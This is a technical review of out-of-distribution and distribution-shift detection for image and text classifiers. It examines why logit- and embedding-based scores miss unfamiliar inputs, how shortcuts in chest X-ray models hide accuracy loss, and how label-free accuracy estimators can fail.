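The maximum logit is a simple and effective score for flagging unfamiliar images, with lower values making an image more suspect. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) offer an explanation in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. Each number in the embedding responds to some pattern in the image. An unfamiliar object has fewer of the patterns the network learned for its classes, so fewer of these numbers are high, and the logits, which are weighted sums of them, are low. If this hypothesis is right, the score mostly reflects the absence of familiar features and reflects very little about any new ones.

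In one experiment, a network learned six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Images from those six classes had about ten embedding values above 1 on average, compared with about six for images from the other four classes.

Dietterich and Guyer then looked for the features behind the low logits. They trained a network on eight kinds of object and blurred the object in each test photograph, leaving the background sharp. An embedding value that falls when the object is blurred must respond to something in the object. They sorted the features into types on this basis and measured how much each type lowered the highest logit in 857 photographs of seven unfamiliar kinds of object. In the most suspect photograph, features that respond to the object and count in favour of the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2, while the three other types together lowered it by 1.3. Across all the photographs,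 the first type accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

They also tested three predictions. The first was that blurring the familiar objects would make them look unfamiliar, and blurring reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The second was that training on more classes would produce more informative features. Adding 80 classes to the training of a network with ten familiar ones raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, although the score still used only the ten familiar logits. The third was that the maximum logit would do better than the Mahalanobis distance, which weights the features in the same way for every class. On five benchmarks, the maximum logit scored between 0.73 and 0.88, and the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.45 and 0.63.

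The blurring prediction is weak evidence because almost any explanation of a logit-based score would predict the same result. The breakdown by type of feature is more convincing, but it explains only how the maximum logit works. The embedding may contain traces of new features that this score doesn't use.

If the hypothesis is right, an image with both a familiar and an unfamiliar object will go undetected, because the familiar object raises the logit. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately. This would be difficult in a chest X-ray, where a rare tumour may overlap with ordinary pneumonia.

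### Scoring the new features

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure the new features directly. They used a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given image x reduces to a single linear map. From this map they obtain a vector w(x), the same size as the image, that shows which parts contributed to the output. Their novelty score is

novelty(x) = 1 − cos(angle between x and w(x))

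which is high when much of the image contributed nothing. They add it to a familiarity score, the total distance from the image's embedding to its two nearest training embeddings.

Sivaprasad and Fritz compared each CIFAR-10 class with the most similar class in CIFAR-100. Adding the novelty score raised average performance from 0.89 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For dogs against wolves it rose from 0.78 to 0.91, but for trucks against pickup trucks it stayed at 0.83. They also report up to 40 percent fewer missed anomalies, but they used the anomalies themselves to help choose the thresholds, which a clinic couldn't do. Over eight benchmarks, their average AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.939 for the best earlier method.

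The improvement is modest, and a clinic would have to replace its classifier with a B-cos network to get it. For similar classes, the method compares w(x) with the features in a late layer instead of the pixels. It can therefore find features that the last part of the network doesn't use, but not features that earlier layers have removed.

### Dogs among the cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's features are unsuited to flagging unfamiliar inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The dogs' embeddings occupied almost the same region as the cats' along the two directions in which the embeddings varied most.

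A network trained to distinguish cats from airplanes can rely on fur or legs, which dogs also have, so it doesn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the general problem the "familiarity trap," in which networks tend to mistake the unfamiliar classes most similar to the training classes for familiar ones, with high confidence. In the clinic, the unfamiliar lung disease most likely to escape detection is one that looks like pneumonia.

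A batch detector might still detect the dogs. Suppose the reference images are divided equally among the three classes, 10 percent of the new images are dogs, and the network labels every dog a cat. The share of images labelled as cats then rises from 33 to 40 percent. With 1,000 images in each set, a test on that share would detect the rise about 87 percent of the time. But if the dogs replaced some of the cats, the test would miss them, as in the earlier example of viral and bacterial pneumonia.

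### Two sources of error

A score can perform poorly because the embedding lacks the necessary information or because the score uses that information badly. To distinguish between these, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector would have the unfamiliar examples. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: textures, plant photographs from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside the training set.

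They also computed the Mahalanobis distance on a small number of principal components, which they chose with the help of the unfamiliar images. Let A_M be the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, A_P its AUROC on the chosen components, and A_O the AUROC of the oracle. The error of the ordinary distance is then

1 − A_M = (1 − A_O) + (A_P − A_M) + (A_O − A_P)

Li and colleagues attribute the first term to indistinguishable features, where familiar and unfamiliar images have embeddings too similar for even the oracle to separate. They attribute the second to irrelevant features, which add variation to the distance without helping to separate the images. The third is the remaining error. If the three AUROCs were 0.70, 0.82 and 0.90, the total error of 0.30 would include 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.08 from other causes.

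Choosing the components improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best components differed from one set of unfamiliar images to another. On the smaller transformer, the components chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and plants.

The clinic can't choose components for a disease it has never seen. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that no method can guarantee a better result than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Batch detectors that reduce an embedding to a few dozen components run a similar risk.

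### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues describe 1 − A_O as irreducible error, which no method based on the features can remove. This would be true if familiar and unfamiliar images had exactly the same distribution of embeddings, but the oracle is linear, so it measures only how well a flat boundary separates the two.

Suppose one number in the embedding is close to −1 or +1 for familiar images and close to 0 for unfamiliar ones. A linear classifier on this number would have an AUROC of 0.5, and the calculation would put the irreducible error at 0.5, but distance from zero would separate the images perfectly. Real embeddings can have a similar arrangement. In the plots that Dietterich and Guyer present, training has moved the familiar classes away from the centre of the embedding space, while unfamiliar images remain near it. When embedding values are never negative, as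 in a ResNet, a linear classifier can partly detect this difference by adding them up, though it may still miss much of it.

A trained oracle also learns from a limited number of examples, so its AUROC is a lower bound on the best AUROC the embedding allows. The true irreducible error may therefore be smaller than 1 − A_O.

In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) had earlier used a nonlinear oracle, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. He treated six CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and four as unfamiliar, and split the CIFAR-100 classes 80 to 20. The table gives AUROC values for a ResNet-34. In the last row, the network itself had also trained on the unfamiliar classes.

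| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best practical score | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle on the same embedding | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, network trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On both datasets, the difference between the practical score and the oracle is larger than the difference between the two networks. Better use of the existing embedding could therefore have helped more than a better embedding. The last row may be too optimistic, since Garrepalli describes training that network on all the data, including the test images. On CIFAR-100, most of the error remained even then, so that error can't be due to the unfamiliar classes being missing from training.

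Garrepalli also trained a network to both classify and reconstruct CIFAR-10 images. The oracle's AUROC on the embedding rose from 0.905 to 0.983, but the best practical score rose only from 0.776 to 0.787. The embedding contained much more information about unfamiliar classes, but the usual scores hardly used the extra information.

The AUROC of 0.537 for dogs shows that the Mahalanobis distance failed, and the two-dimensional plot suggests why, but a nonlinear oracle might still have found differences between dogs and cats in the other dimensions. The evidence that the features are indistinguishable is stronger on ImageNet-OOD, where the oracle had examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs and still made errors. Li and colleagues report that this error falls only slowly as pretrained encoders get much larger.

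### Confidence in images and text

A further problem with scores based on logits is that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its classes to choose, not whether the image belongs to any of them.

A familiar image can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, each with a valid label, and Li and colleagues found that networks were less certain about these photographs than about others. They also found that logit-based scores distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Similarly, a clinic's detector might flag an ordinary X-ray because the signs of pneumonia are faint.

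Unfamiliar images can also produce confident predictions. On photographs of striped textures, every logit-based score did about as well as chance. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

Li and colleagues measured how common such errors were in 14 networks. Their FPR@95 is again the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts. An uninformative score would have an FPR@95 of 95 percent. Averaged over the three sets of unfamiliar images, FPR@95 was 66.5 percent for the maximum softmax probability and above 60 percent for the maximum logit, energy and entropy.

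They found similar failures with text. The language model BART was trained on the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and its accuracy was 96.3 percent. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, four logit-based scores had an FPR@95 between 95.0 and 95.7 percent, no better than chance. On QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles, their FPR@95 was between 82.6 and 88.4 percent.

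QNLI is a better example of a harmful failure than SNLI because it is a different task from MultiNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so BART's confident answers on it may well have been correct, and an alarm would then have served little purpose.

Combining the two kinds of score did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the maximum softmax probability, which helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on plants or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features with logits, was similarly inconsistent. Li and colleagues also tried to account for uncertainty about the network's weights by using a probability distribution over the weights of a three-class last layer. Detection became worse as they added training data, because more data reduced uncertainty about the weights without making the unfamiliar inputs any more familiar.

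### Domain feature collapse

A pneumonia classifier trained only on chest X-rays doesn't need to represent that its inputs are X-rays, because this is true of every training image and can't help predict the label. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training on a single kind of image, or domain, removes the features that identify the domain. The classifier could then fail to flag even a handwritten digit as unfamiliar.

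They prove a theorem about this loss. It uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing b reduces uncertainty about a and is zero only if the two are independent. The main assumptions are:

1. The image x consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other.
2. In the training data, the class features determine the label y.
3. The representation z is a function of the image and keeps all of its information about the label.
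4. Among all such representations, training finds one that minimises L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y), where β is a constant.

L is the information bottleneck objective. Its first term penalises information that the representation keeps about the image, and its second rewards information that the representation keeps about the label. By the theorem, I(x_d; z) = 0 under these assumptions.

Yang and colleagues prove this by comparing three types of representation. A shorter argument uses H(z), the entropy of z, which is the total amount of information in it. Since z is a function of x, I(x; z) equals H(z). The third assumption fixes I(z; y) at H(y), the entropy of the label, so minimising L means minimising H(z). H(z) can't be smaller than H(y), because z must contain the label. At the minimum the two are equal, and z contains only the label. The label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d,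 so z is also independent of x_d.

By this argument, the fourth assumption is also demanding, because the ideal representation has exactly one value per class, as in complete neural collapse. It would contain nothing about the patient's sex, the scanner or the severity of the disease. Ordinary training with cross-entropy doesn't minimise L, and decoding experiments regularly find features in embeddings that the task didn't require. Yang and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, but the theorem establishes this only for an ideal representation, and they acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

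### Eleven narrow datasets

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues assembled 11 datasets that each cover one domain, such as colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, food, playing cards or yoga poses. They left a random third of the classes out of training and used images from those classes as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain. They repeated this five times. They took unfamiliar images from other domains from eight datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

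The table shows results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on each dataset. The figures are averages over ten datasets, excluding a set of rock photographs discussed below. Yang and colleagues don't define FPR@95, but their discussion of false positives implies that it is the percentage of familiar images the detector flags when it flags 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones, which is the reverse of Li and colleagues' convention. Lower is still better, and random guessing still scores 95.

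| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| Pretrained DINOv2 features alone | 79.7 | 0.9 |

With the maximum softmax probability, a hospital would have to tolerate false alarms on 38.9 percent of its ordinary images to catch 95 percent of images from other domains. For the colon classifier, the false alarm rate was 38.2 percent with handwritten digits and 96.1 percent with textures. It was only 3.3 percent with chest X-rays, so even this classifier's softmax outputs usually distinguished one kind of medical image from another. The 53 percent that the paper's abstract gives for digits is the average over all eight sets.

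As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose domain filtering, which adds an independent encoder, DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. The filter measures how far a new image's DINOv2 embedding lies from its nearest neighbours in the training set, and rejects the image if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances among training images. Images that pass then receive an ordinary OOD score based on the fine-tuned network's features. The filter leaves most decisions about same-domain images to the fine-tuned network, whereas averaging the two scores would let each detector's weakness affect the other.

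The filter reduced the error on other domains from 25.8 to 2.5 percent and barely affected the result on unseen classes. It worked poorly on the rock photographs, where the error remained at 52.5 percent. Those photographs include outliers, such as a marble kitchen countertop, which raised the threshold so far that the filter accepted many images from other domains. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced the error to 27.9 percent.

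None of the detectors would reliably flag the patient with the unfamiliar lung disease. On unseen classes from the same domain, every error rate in the table is close to 60 percent or higher. The pretrained features alone did worst, because the difference between two classes of colon tissue may be tiny compared with other variation among such images.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem concerns mutual information under the training distribution. If every training image is an X-ray, the domain is constant and so has zero mutual information with any representation, even one that keeps the whole image. Yang and colleagues exclude constants, so their proof requires domain features that vary somewhat within the training data. But independence over the training values doesn't determine how the network responds to values absent from training.

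For example, let c be 1 for healthy patients and 2 for patients with pneumonia, and let d be an exposure setting that varies between 0 and 1 in the training data. Compare two representations:

z₁ = c and z₂ = c × max(1, d)

On the training data, the two representations are identical and independent of d. For an image with d = 5, the first representation is still 1 or 2, so no detector can use it to find the problem. The second is 5 or 10, far from anything in training, so a simple distance measure would flag it. Both representations satisfy the theorem, and the training objective doesn't favor either one.

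The experiments suggest that real networks often behave like the second representation. On kidney tissue, the fine-tuned ResNet had an error of 76.6 percent on other domains with the maximum softmax probability, but only 3.8 percent with the Mahalanobis distance. The embedding therefore differed strongly between kidney tissue and other images, but the softmax score did not reflect this difference. A DINOv2 network fine-tuned on colon tissue had an error of 0.3 percent with the Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that collapse is not inevitable.

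For partial collapse, Yang and colleagues rely on Fano's inequality, which relates error to information. If half the images come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, any detector with error rate e satisfies

I(domain; z) ≥ 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

where the information is in bits and cannot exceed 1. An error rate of 10 percent proves that z contains at least 0.53 bits about the domain. An error rate of 50 percent proves only that it contains at least zero, which is always true. Good detection shows that the information is present, but poor detection doesn't show that it is missing. Yang and colleagues concede this point and say that they did not measure the mutual information directly.

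Their best evidence for a loss comes from comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning, because the architecture and the type of score stay the same. With nearest neighbours, fine-tuning raised the average error on other domains from 0.9 to 25.4 percent, while the error on unseen classes fell from 79.7 to 61.9 percent. Fine-tuning on a narrow task therefore made other domains harder to recognise by distance. A nonlinear oracle trained on the fine-tuned embeddings could help show how much of the information was lost and how much was still present but not captured by the distance.

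## Do the missed changes matter for the model's accuracy?

The best defence of own-representation detectors is that the changes they miss can't disturb the model's predictions. If a pneumonia classifier ignores necklaces, a detector that works from its outputs will never raise an alarm about them, and a hospital has no use for such an alarm. Engineers often make a model ignore something on purpose. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) point out in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that a shift is not always harmful, because methods such as training on altered copies of the data can help a model cope with inputs unlike its training set.

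But accuracy depends on the true labels as well as on the predictions, and the labels can change while the predictions stay the same.

### When a missed change is harmless

Let Z be the softmax vector, or any other representation that determines the prediction, and let f(Z) be the class that the model predicts. Let r_P(z) be the error rate among reference X-rays with Z = z, the share whose true label differs from f(z). The overall error rate is the average of these rates:

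R_P = Σ P(z) r_P(z), summed over the values z.

The same formula holds in deployment with Q in place of P. Suppose that Q(Y | Z) = P(Y | Z), so that X-rays with a given output are as likely to show pneumonia as before. The prediction for that output is the same too, so r_Q(z) = r_P(z) and

R_Q = Σ Q(z) r_P(z).

The error rate now depends on the shift only through the distribution of Z. If that distribution is also unchanged, then Q(z) = P(z), so R_Q = R_P.

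Outputs and labels then have the same joint distribution as before, so the model's calibration and the share of sick patients it finds are also the same. These measures can still change within a group. For example, the model might become less accurate for women and more accurate for men by the same amount.

The defence also applies to small changes in the outputs. Each r_P(z) lies between 0 and 1, so as long as P(Y | Z) stays fixed, the two error rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of Z. If that distance is 0.02, a test on 500 X-rays could easily miss the shift, but accuracy would fall by at most 2 percentage points.

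The proof doesn't cover a detector that tests only part of an embedding. For instance, the 64 principal components that Badea and colleagues used don't determine the model's predictions, so the predictions can change while the distribution of the components stays the same.

When P(Y | Z) does change, the difference between the error rates has two parts:

R_Q − R_P = Σ [Q(z) − P(z)] r_P(z) + Σ Q(z) [r_Q(z) − r_P(z)]

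The first sum is the effect of a change in how common each output is, which the hospital can estimate from labelled reference X-rays and unlabelled new ones. The second is the effect of a change in what each output means, which the hospital needs new labels to estimate. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) use the same split in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* to bound a model's error in a new setting, and they mark the second part "unobservable". If the distribution of Z stays the same, the first sum is zero and any loss of accuracy comes from the second, as the whole 35-point fall did in the two-bit example.

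### How covariate shift becomes concept drift

The second sum can be large even if the rule linking the full image to the label never changes. The probability of a label given Z is an average over all the images that share that value of Z:

Q(Y | z) = Σ P(Y | x) Q(x) / Σ Q(x), where both sums run over the images x with φ(x) = z.

Covariate shift leaves P(Y | x) alone but changes the weights Q(x), which can change the average.

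Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray positive whenever part of the lung is opaque. Pneumonia or fluid from heart failure can cause this. A subtle sign inside the opacity helps to distinguish them, but the classifier ignores it. Pneumonia is present in 95 percent of opaque X-rays with the sign and 20 percent of those without it. At validation, 80 percent of opaque X-rays have the sign, so the probability of pneumonia given a positive prediction is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 80 percent. Later, pneumonia becomes rarer just as the hospital opens a heart clinic. The number of opaque X-rays stays the same, but only 40 percent of them have the sign, so the probability falls to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 50 percent.

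Half of the positive predictions are now wrong, but the distribution of predictions is the same. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because if one X-ray in ten is opaque, false positives rise only from 2 to 5 percent of all X-rays.

Johansson and colleagues write that P(Y | Z) is safe from covariate shift in general only if φ is invertible, meaning that one could recover the whole image from Z. This is stricter than necessary, since a representation that is sufficient in Tasche's sense, such as one that discards only necklaces, is also safe. Johansson and colleagues allow for something similar elsewhere, noting that the unobservable term is zero if the lost information matters equally for predicting labels in both settings.

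The question arises in domain adaptation, where researchers use labelled data from one setting (the source) and unlabelled data from another (the target) to build a model for the target. A popular method trains a representation to have the same distribution in both settings. This deliberately puts the shift in the representation's blind spot, in the hope that the model will work equally well in both.

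In an example from Johansson and colleagues, a missed shift may or may not harm accuracy. Each input is a point in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half. The source data fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target data fill the other two. Horizontal position also predicts the label perfectly in the source, because the points in the upper half are exactly those on the left. Each position taken alone has the same distribution in source and target, so a detector that uses only one of them misses the shift. A model that uses vertical position makes no errors on the target, while one that uses horizontal position is always wrong. The available data don't distinguish these two models, so even a detector that used both positions, and would find the shift immediately, couldn't tell whether the model had failed.

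Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a representation from which no classifier can be accurate on both source and target data. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. In both settings, the label is 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 otherwise, so one rule on the original inputs is correct for both. The representation adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, which spreads both evenly between 0 and 1. The label is then 1 in the upper half of that range for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any classifier that labels a value correctly in one setting labels it incorrectly in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100 percent.

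They also bound the target error by the sum of the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and the difference between the two labelling rules. If one applies the bound to Z, a shift detector measures only the distance between the distributions. In their example that distance is zero and the difference between the labelling rules is as large as it can be.

They also show that if Z has the same distribution in both settings but the class frequencies differ, the two error rates must add up to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1) between the class frequencies. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which only match representations and reduce the source error are "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

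For a rise in pneumonia from 10 to 50 percent of patients, this bound is only about 7 percent. With two classes, a simpler argument gives a bound of 40 percent. Let q be the share of positive predictions, which is the same before and after the rise. An error rate can't be smaller than the gap between q and the true share of pneumonia. The gaps |q − 0.10| and |q − 0.50| add up to at least 0.40, so the error rates before and after the rise do too. A model with a 5 percent error rate before the rise would therefore have an error rate of at least 35 percent after it. If a hospital learns from laboratory tests that pneumonia has become much more common, it should treat an unchanged distribution of predictions as a warning about the model's accuracy.

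### Which features make a missed change harmful

A change's effect on accuracy depends on whether the model encodes the changed feature and whether that feature bears on the label. In the table, a feature bears on the label if it helps predict the disease in deployment.

| Feature | Encoded? | Bears on the label? | Effect of a change in how common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | Yes | Yes | The outputs shift, and accuracy may rise or fall |
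| Metal token in the corner | Yes | No | The outputs shift, and accuracy often falls |
| Necklace | No | No | The outputs and accuracy stay the same |
| Fine sign inside the opacity | No | Yes | The outputs may stay the same while accuracy changes |

The defence holds for the necklace but not for the fine sign. A missed change in the fine sign can also be an improvement. If every opaque X-ray had the sign, 95 percent of positive predictions would be correct.

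A hospital may be unable to tell from its training data whether a missed change affects something relevant to the diagnosis, such as the lungs, or something irrelevant, such as a necklace. If a metal token in the training images matches every diagnosis, the token alone is enough to predict the diagnosis, and the lungs appear as irrelevant as the necklace.

The hospital can do better for characteristics it records, such as sex or scanner. Suppose that among reference X-rays with the same output, men and women are equally likely to have pneumonia. If only the share of women changes, P(Y | Z) stays the same, because it is an average of two equal probabilities. As long as the distribution of Z also stayed the same, the output tests that missed changes in the share of women would have missed nothing harmful to accuracy. If the probabilities differ between men and women, the same change could affect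 accuracy.

### Shortcuts in medical imaging

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence that medical models rely on shortcuts. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana, all in the United States. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate X-rays with pneumonia from those without, of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

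Much of the network's AUROC of 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at the NIH, and ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this shortcut is useless, the network's AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from these two sources. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

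Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They built training sets with equal numbers of patients from both hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Share with pneumonia in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 percent | 0.899 | 0.641 |
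| 9 / 1 percent | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 / 5 percent | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 / 9 percent | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 percent | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to do on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it did on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The three sources also labelled their X-rays differently, which may explain part of the gap in the first experiment. This is less likely to explain the pattern in the table, since every network in it used the same sources.

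Zech and colleagues didn't run a shift detector, so their results don't prove that an output test would have missed the problem. A move to Indiana changes so much about the images that the outputs may well have shifted. A change within the original hospitals could be harder to detect. Suppose the higher rate of pneumonia moved from Mount Sinai to the NIH while each hospital still supplied half of the X-rays. A network like the one in the first row, if it relied mainly on the hospital, would still give Mount Sinai's patients the high scores. The distribution of its outputs would stay much the same, but its ranking of patients could become worse than chance.

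A single hospital can have the same problem. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it was right every time. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1 percent of the ward patients had pneumonia, against 32.8 percent in the emergency department. If the departments swapped some of their scanners, a model that had learned to associate scanner type with pneumonia could become less accurate, even though each type still produced the same share of the X-rays.

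The COVID-19 pandemic produced more extreme cases. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) copied the design of several published models. Their positive and negative training X-rays came from separate collections, so anything that identified the collection also identified the diagnosis. The copies did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did models trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the original collections.

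DeGrave and colleagues also edited images to find out what the models used. They swapped the markers that indicate the patient's left or right side between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. On the negative X-ray, the swap raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Moving the shoulders to the top of another image raised the log odds by 6.57. They warn that even a test at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, may work there too.

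In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report results from a single institution, where a COVID-19 classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on X-rays from the first year of the pandemic but only 0.67 on a second set, which extended to January 2022. This kind of change over time is closer to what a monitoring system has to deal with than a move to another hospital. The drop alone isn't evidence of a shortcut, since the disease, the patients and the treatments all changed over the same period.

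### Estimating accuracy from the outputs

Some methods estimate the model's accuracy on the hospital's new X-rays without labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this is impossible in general without assumptions that determine Q(Y | X). Assuming label shift is enough, and so is assuming covariate shift if every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old. But the same unlabelled data can imply different accuracies under these two assumptions, so no method is right in both cases.

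If a shift leaves the distribution of the model's outputs unchanged, an accuracy estimator that uses only those outputs must give the same estimate as if there had been no shift, even if the labels have changed.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates a model's error rate on new data from its confidence. It uses labelled reference data to find a threshold such that the share of inputs with confidence below it equals the error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new inputs below the same threshold. For example, if the model misclassifies 10 percent of the reference X-rays and 10 percent have a confidence below 0.7, then a batch with 18 percent below 0.7 has an estimated error rate of 18 percent. The method assumes that the share of inputs below the threshold still equals the error rate after the shift.

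It can survive the failure of a shortcut if the model also uses the core feature. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple model with one core feature and one shortcut, and a numerical example shows why. Suppose the model adds two numbers, one from the lungs and one from the marker. The lungs contribute between 0 and 4 towards the right answer, with all values equally likely. The marker contributes 1 towards the right answer if it agrees with the lungs, and 1 against it if not. The model takes its class from the sign of the total and its confidence from the size.

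When the marker agrees, the total is at least 1 and the model is always right. When it disagrees, the total lies between −1 and 3, so the model is wrong a quarter of the time. A quarter of these totals also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so 0.5 is the right threshold. If the marker disagrees for 5 percent of patients at validation, the error rate and the share of patients below the threshold are both 1.25 percent. If it disagrees for 40 percent in deployment, both are 10 percent, so the estimate is exactly right.

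Now suppose the signs in the lungs also become fainter and contribute only between 0 and 1. When the marker points the other way, the total is never above 0 and the model is always wrong, but only half of these totals are smaller in size than the threshold. The true error rate is therefore 40 percent, while the estimate is 20 percent. Garg and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. If the model gave the lungs no weight, every total would have a size of 1, and the estimate would stay the same however often the marker was wrong. Their proof excludes this case by requiring the model to give the core feature a positive weight.

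In a simulation of this kind of shift, ATC estimated accuracy almost perfectly as the shortcut weakened. Average confidence and the rate of disagreement between two separately trained models both failed to do so. On real data, ATC's estimates were usually within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. Its average error was larger on BREEDS, a group of benchmarks in which familiar classes can contain unfamiliar subtypes. After calibration, the entropy version of ATC had an average error of 4 to 10 points when the subtypes were familiar and 7 to 18 points when they were new.

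*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that uses similar quantities, such as the largest softmax probability and the entropy. A logistic regression trained on labelled data converts them into a probability that the prediction is correct. The filter averages these probabilities over the reference set and over the new data, then tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin the hospital chooses. The null hypothesis is that the model has become unsuitable. The filter returns "suitable" only if the test rejects this hypothesis, and "inconclusive" otherwise, so a small sample doesn't count in the model's favour.

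On a benchmark of satellite images, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points. But its estimated probabilities must be well calibrated on the new data, which Pouget and colleagues acknowledge nobody can ensure without assumptions about the shift. If a shortcut fails and the outputs keep their distribution, the average estimated probability also stays the same. With enough X-rays, the filter would then classify the model as suitable even though its accuracy had fallen from 95 to 60 percent. This is worse than a missed alarm because the hospital would have apparent statistical evidence that the model still works. Pouget and colleagues propose ongoing quality checks and an adjusted margin as a partial remedy.

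### Training a second model to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper bound on the error rate instead of an estimate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on reference data and disagree with it on new data. The disagreement discrepancy Δ is the rate of disagreement on the new data minus the rate on the reference data. If the critic's labels were the true ones, Δ would be exactly the rise in the model's error rate. The method assumes that some simple critic has a discrepancy at least as large as that of the true labels. With n reference inputs and m new ones, the bound

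error on new data ≤ error on reference data + Δ + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 reference X-rays, 500 new ones and δ = 0.01, the last term alone is almost 10 percentage points.

The critic is a linear classifier on the monitored model's embedding or logits, so it has the same blind spot. If Z has the same distribution in both sets, two classifiers that depend only on Z must disagree equally often in both, so Δ is zero for every critic. For a model with a 5 percent error rate on the reference data, the bound would be about 15 percent, even if a shortcut had failed and raised the true error rate to 40 percent.

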